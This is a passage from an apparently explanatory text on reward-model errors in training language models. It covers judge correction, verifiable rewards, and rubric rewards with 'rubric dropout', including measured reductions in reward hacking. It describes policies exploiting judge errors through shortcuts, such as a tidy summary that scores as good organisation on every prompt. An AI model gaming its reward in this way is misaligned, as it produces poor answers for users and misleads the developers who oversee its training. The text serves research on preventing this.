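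One can sample from the envelope by drawing responses from π_j and keeping rare ones more often, or by training a policy with an extra reward for rarity. The first option needs no more training, but it rejects nearly every draw if βS is large.

When the output is a long text, almost every response can be much rarer than e^(−βS). These responses then all receive nearly the same bonus, so the envelope is close to π_j. Labelling the outputs of the judge-optimised policy is still useful because they show what the judge overrates. But Dandapanthula and colleagues found that the extra weight on rare responses is necessary when the judge overrates several kinds of bad response to different degrees, since otherwise most of the labels go to the most overrated kind.

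The guarantee assumes that both the true reward and the corrected judge stay within the limits S and M of the original judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot verify this. In the example with many bad responses, the judge overrated them by 1.5 points, so S would have to be at least 1.5. If developers set S too low, the guarantee no longer covers the policy they want to reach. The method kept invented vital signs rare in the clinical notes, but the correction there also depended on the labels being right and on the rewritten instructions applying them to new notes.

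### Rewards that a program can check

If a program can determine whether a response is correct, the reward has no error for an optimiser to exploit. Developers use answer keys for mathematics and tests for code. With such a check, the coverage coefficient doesn't matter, because e is zero for every response, not just small on average. This assumes that the check covers everything that matters. An answer key accepts a correct number reached through faulty reasoning, and a set of tests accepts a program that fails only on untested cases.

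In the medicine conversation, a program could check whether the response gives the right interval between doses, but it could not easily check whether the advice is clear to a worried user, whether a clarifying question is worth asking, or whether the tone is right. If the reward depended only on the interval, the policy could earn a high reward for a response that is poor in these other ways.

Rubrics extend the approach to such qualities by splitting a judgement into criteria. If s_k is 1 when a judge model considers criterion k satisfied and 0 otherwise, the reward is

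r̂ = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

where the w_k are weights. People can read and correct the criteria, which they cannot do with a reward model's internal calculations. The judge can still be wrong about each one, however, which leaves room for shortcuts like the tidy summary that passes as good organisation on every prompt.

Rubric dropout, as Yang and colleagues call it, makes such shortcuts less reliable. At each training step, the method removes a random 30–50% of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and scores the response on the rest. It uses the same criteria for all responses to the same prompt, so their scores remain comparable. A variant removes similar criteria together. If three criteria cover nearly the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, removing them independently eliminates the requirement only 12.5% of the time, while removing them together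 eliminates it 50% of the time.

Dropout raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions. On science questions, the decline from the peak shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4, so dropout reduced the reward hacking but didn't stop it. Yang and colleagues compare the changing subsets to an ensemble that needs no extra judges. But the same judge marks every subset, so this ensemble can't correct a mistake the judge makes about many criteria at once.

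Some developers add criteria that penalise known failures, but these miss failures nobody has seen yet. A rubric also has to fit the conversation history. Developers can prepare one for an opening question, but later histories depend on what the assistant and the user write. In the medicine conversation, nobody could have known that the third response should say "four o'clock" until the user mentioned drinking the powder at noon. A model could write the criteria during the conversation, but anything it left out would become an error in the reward.
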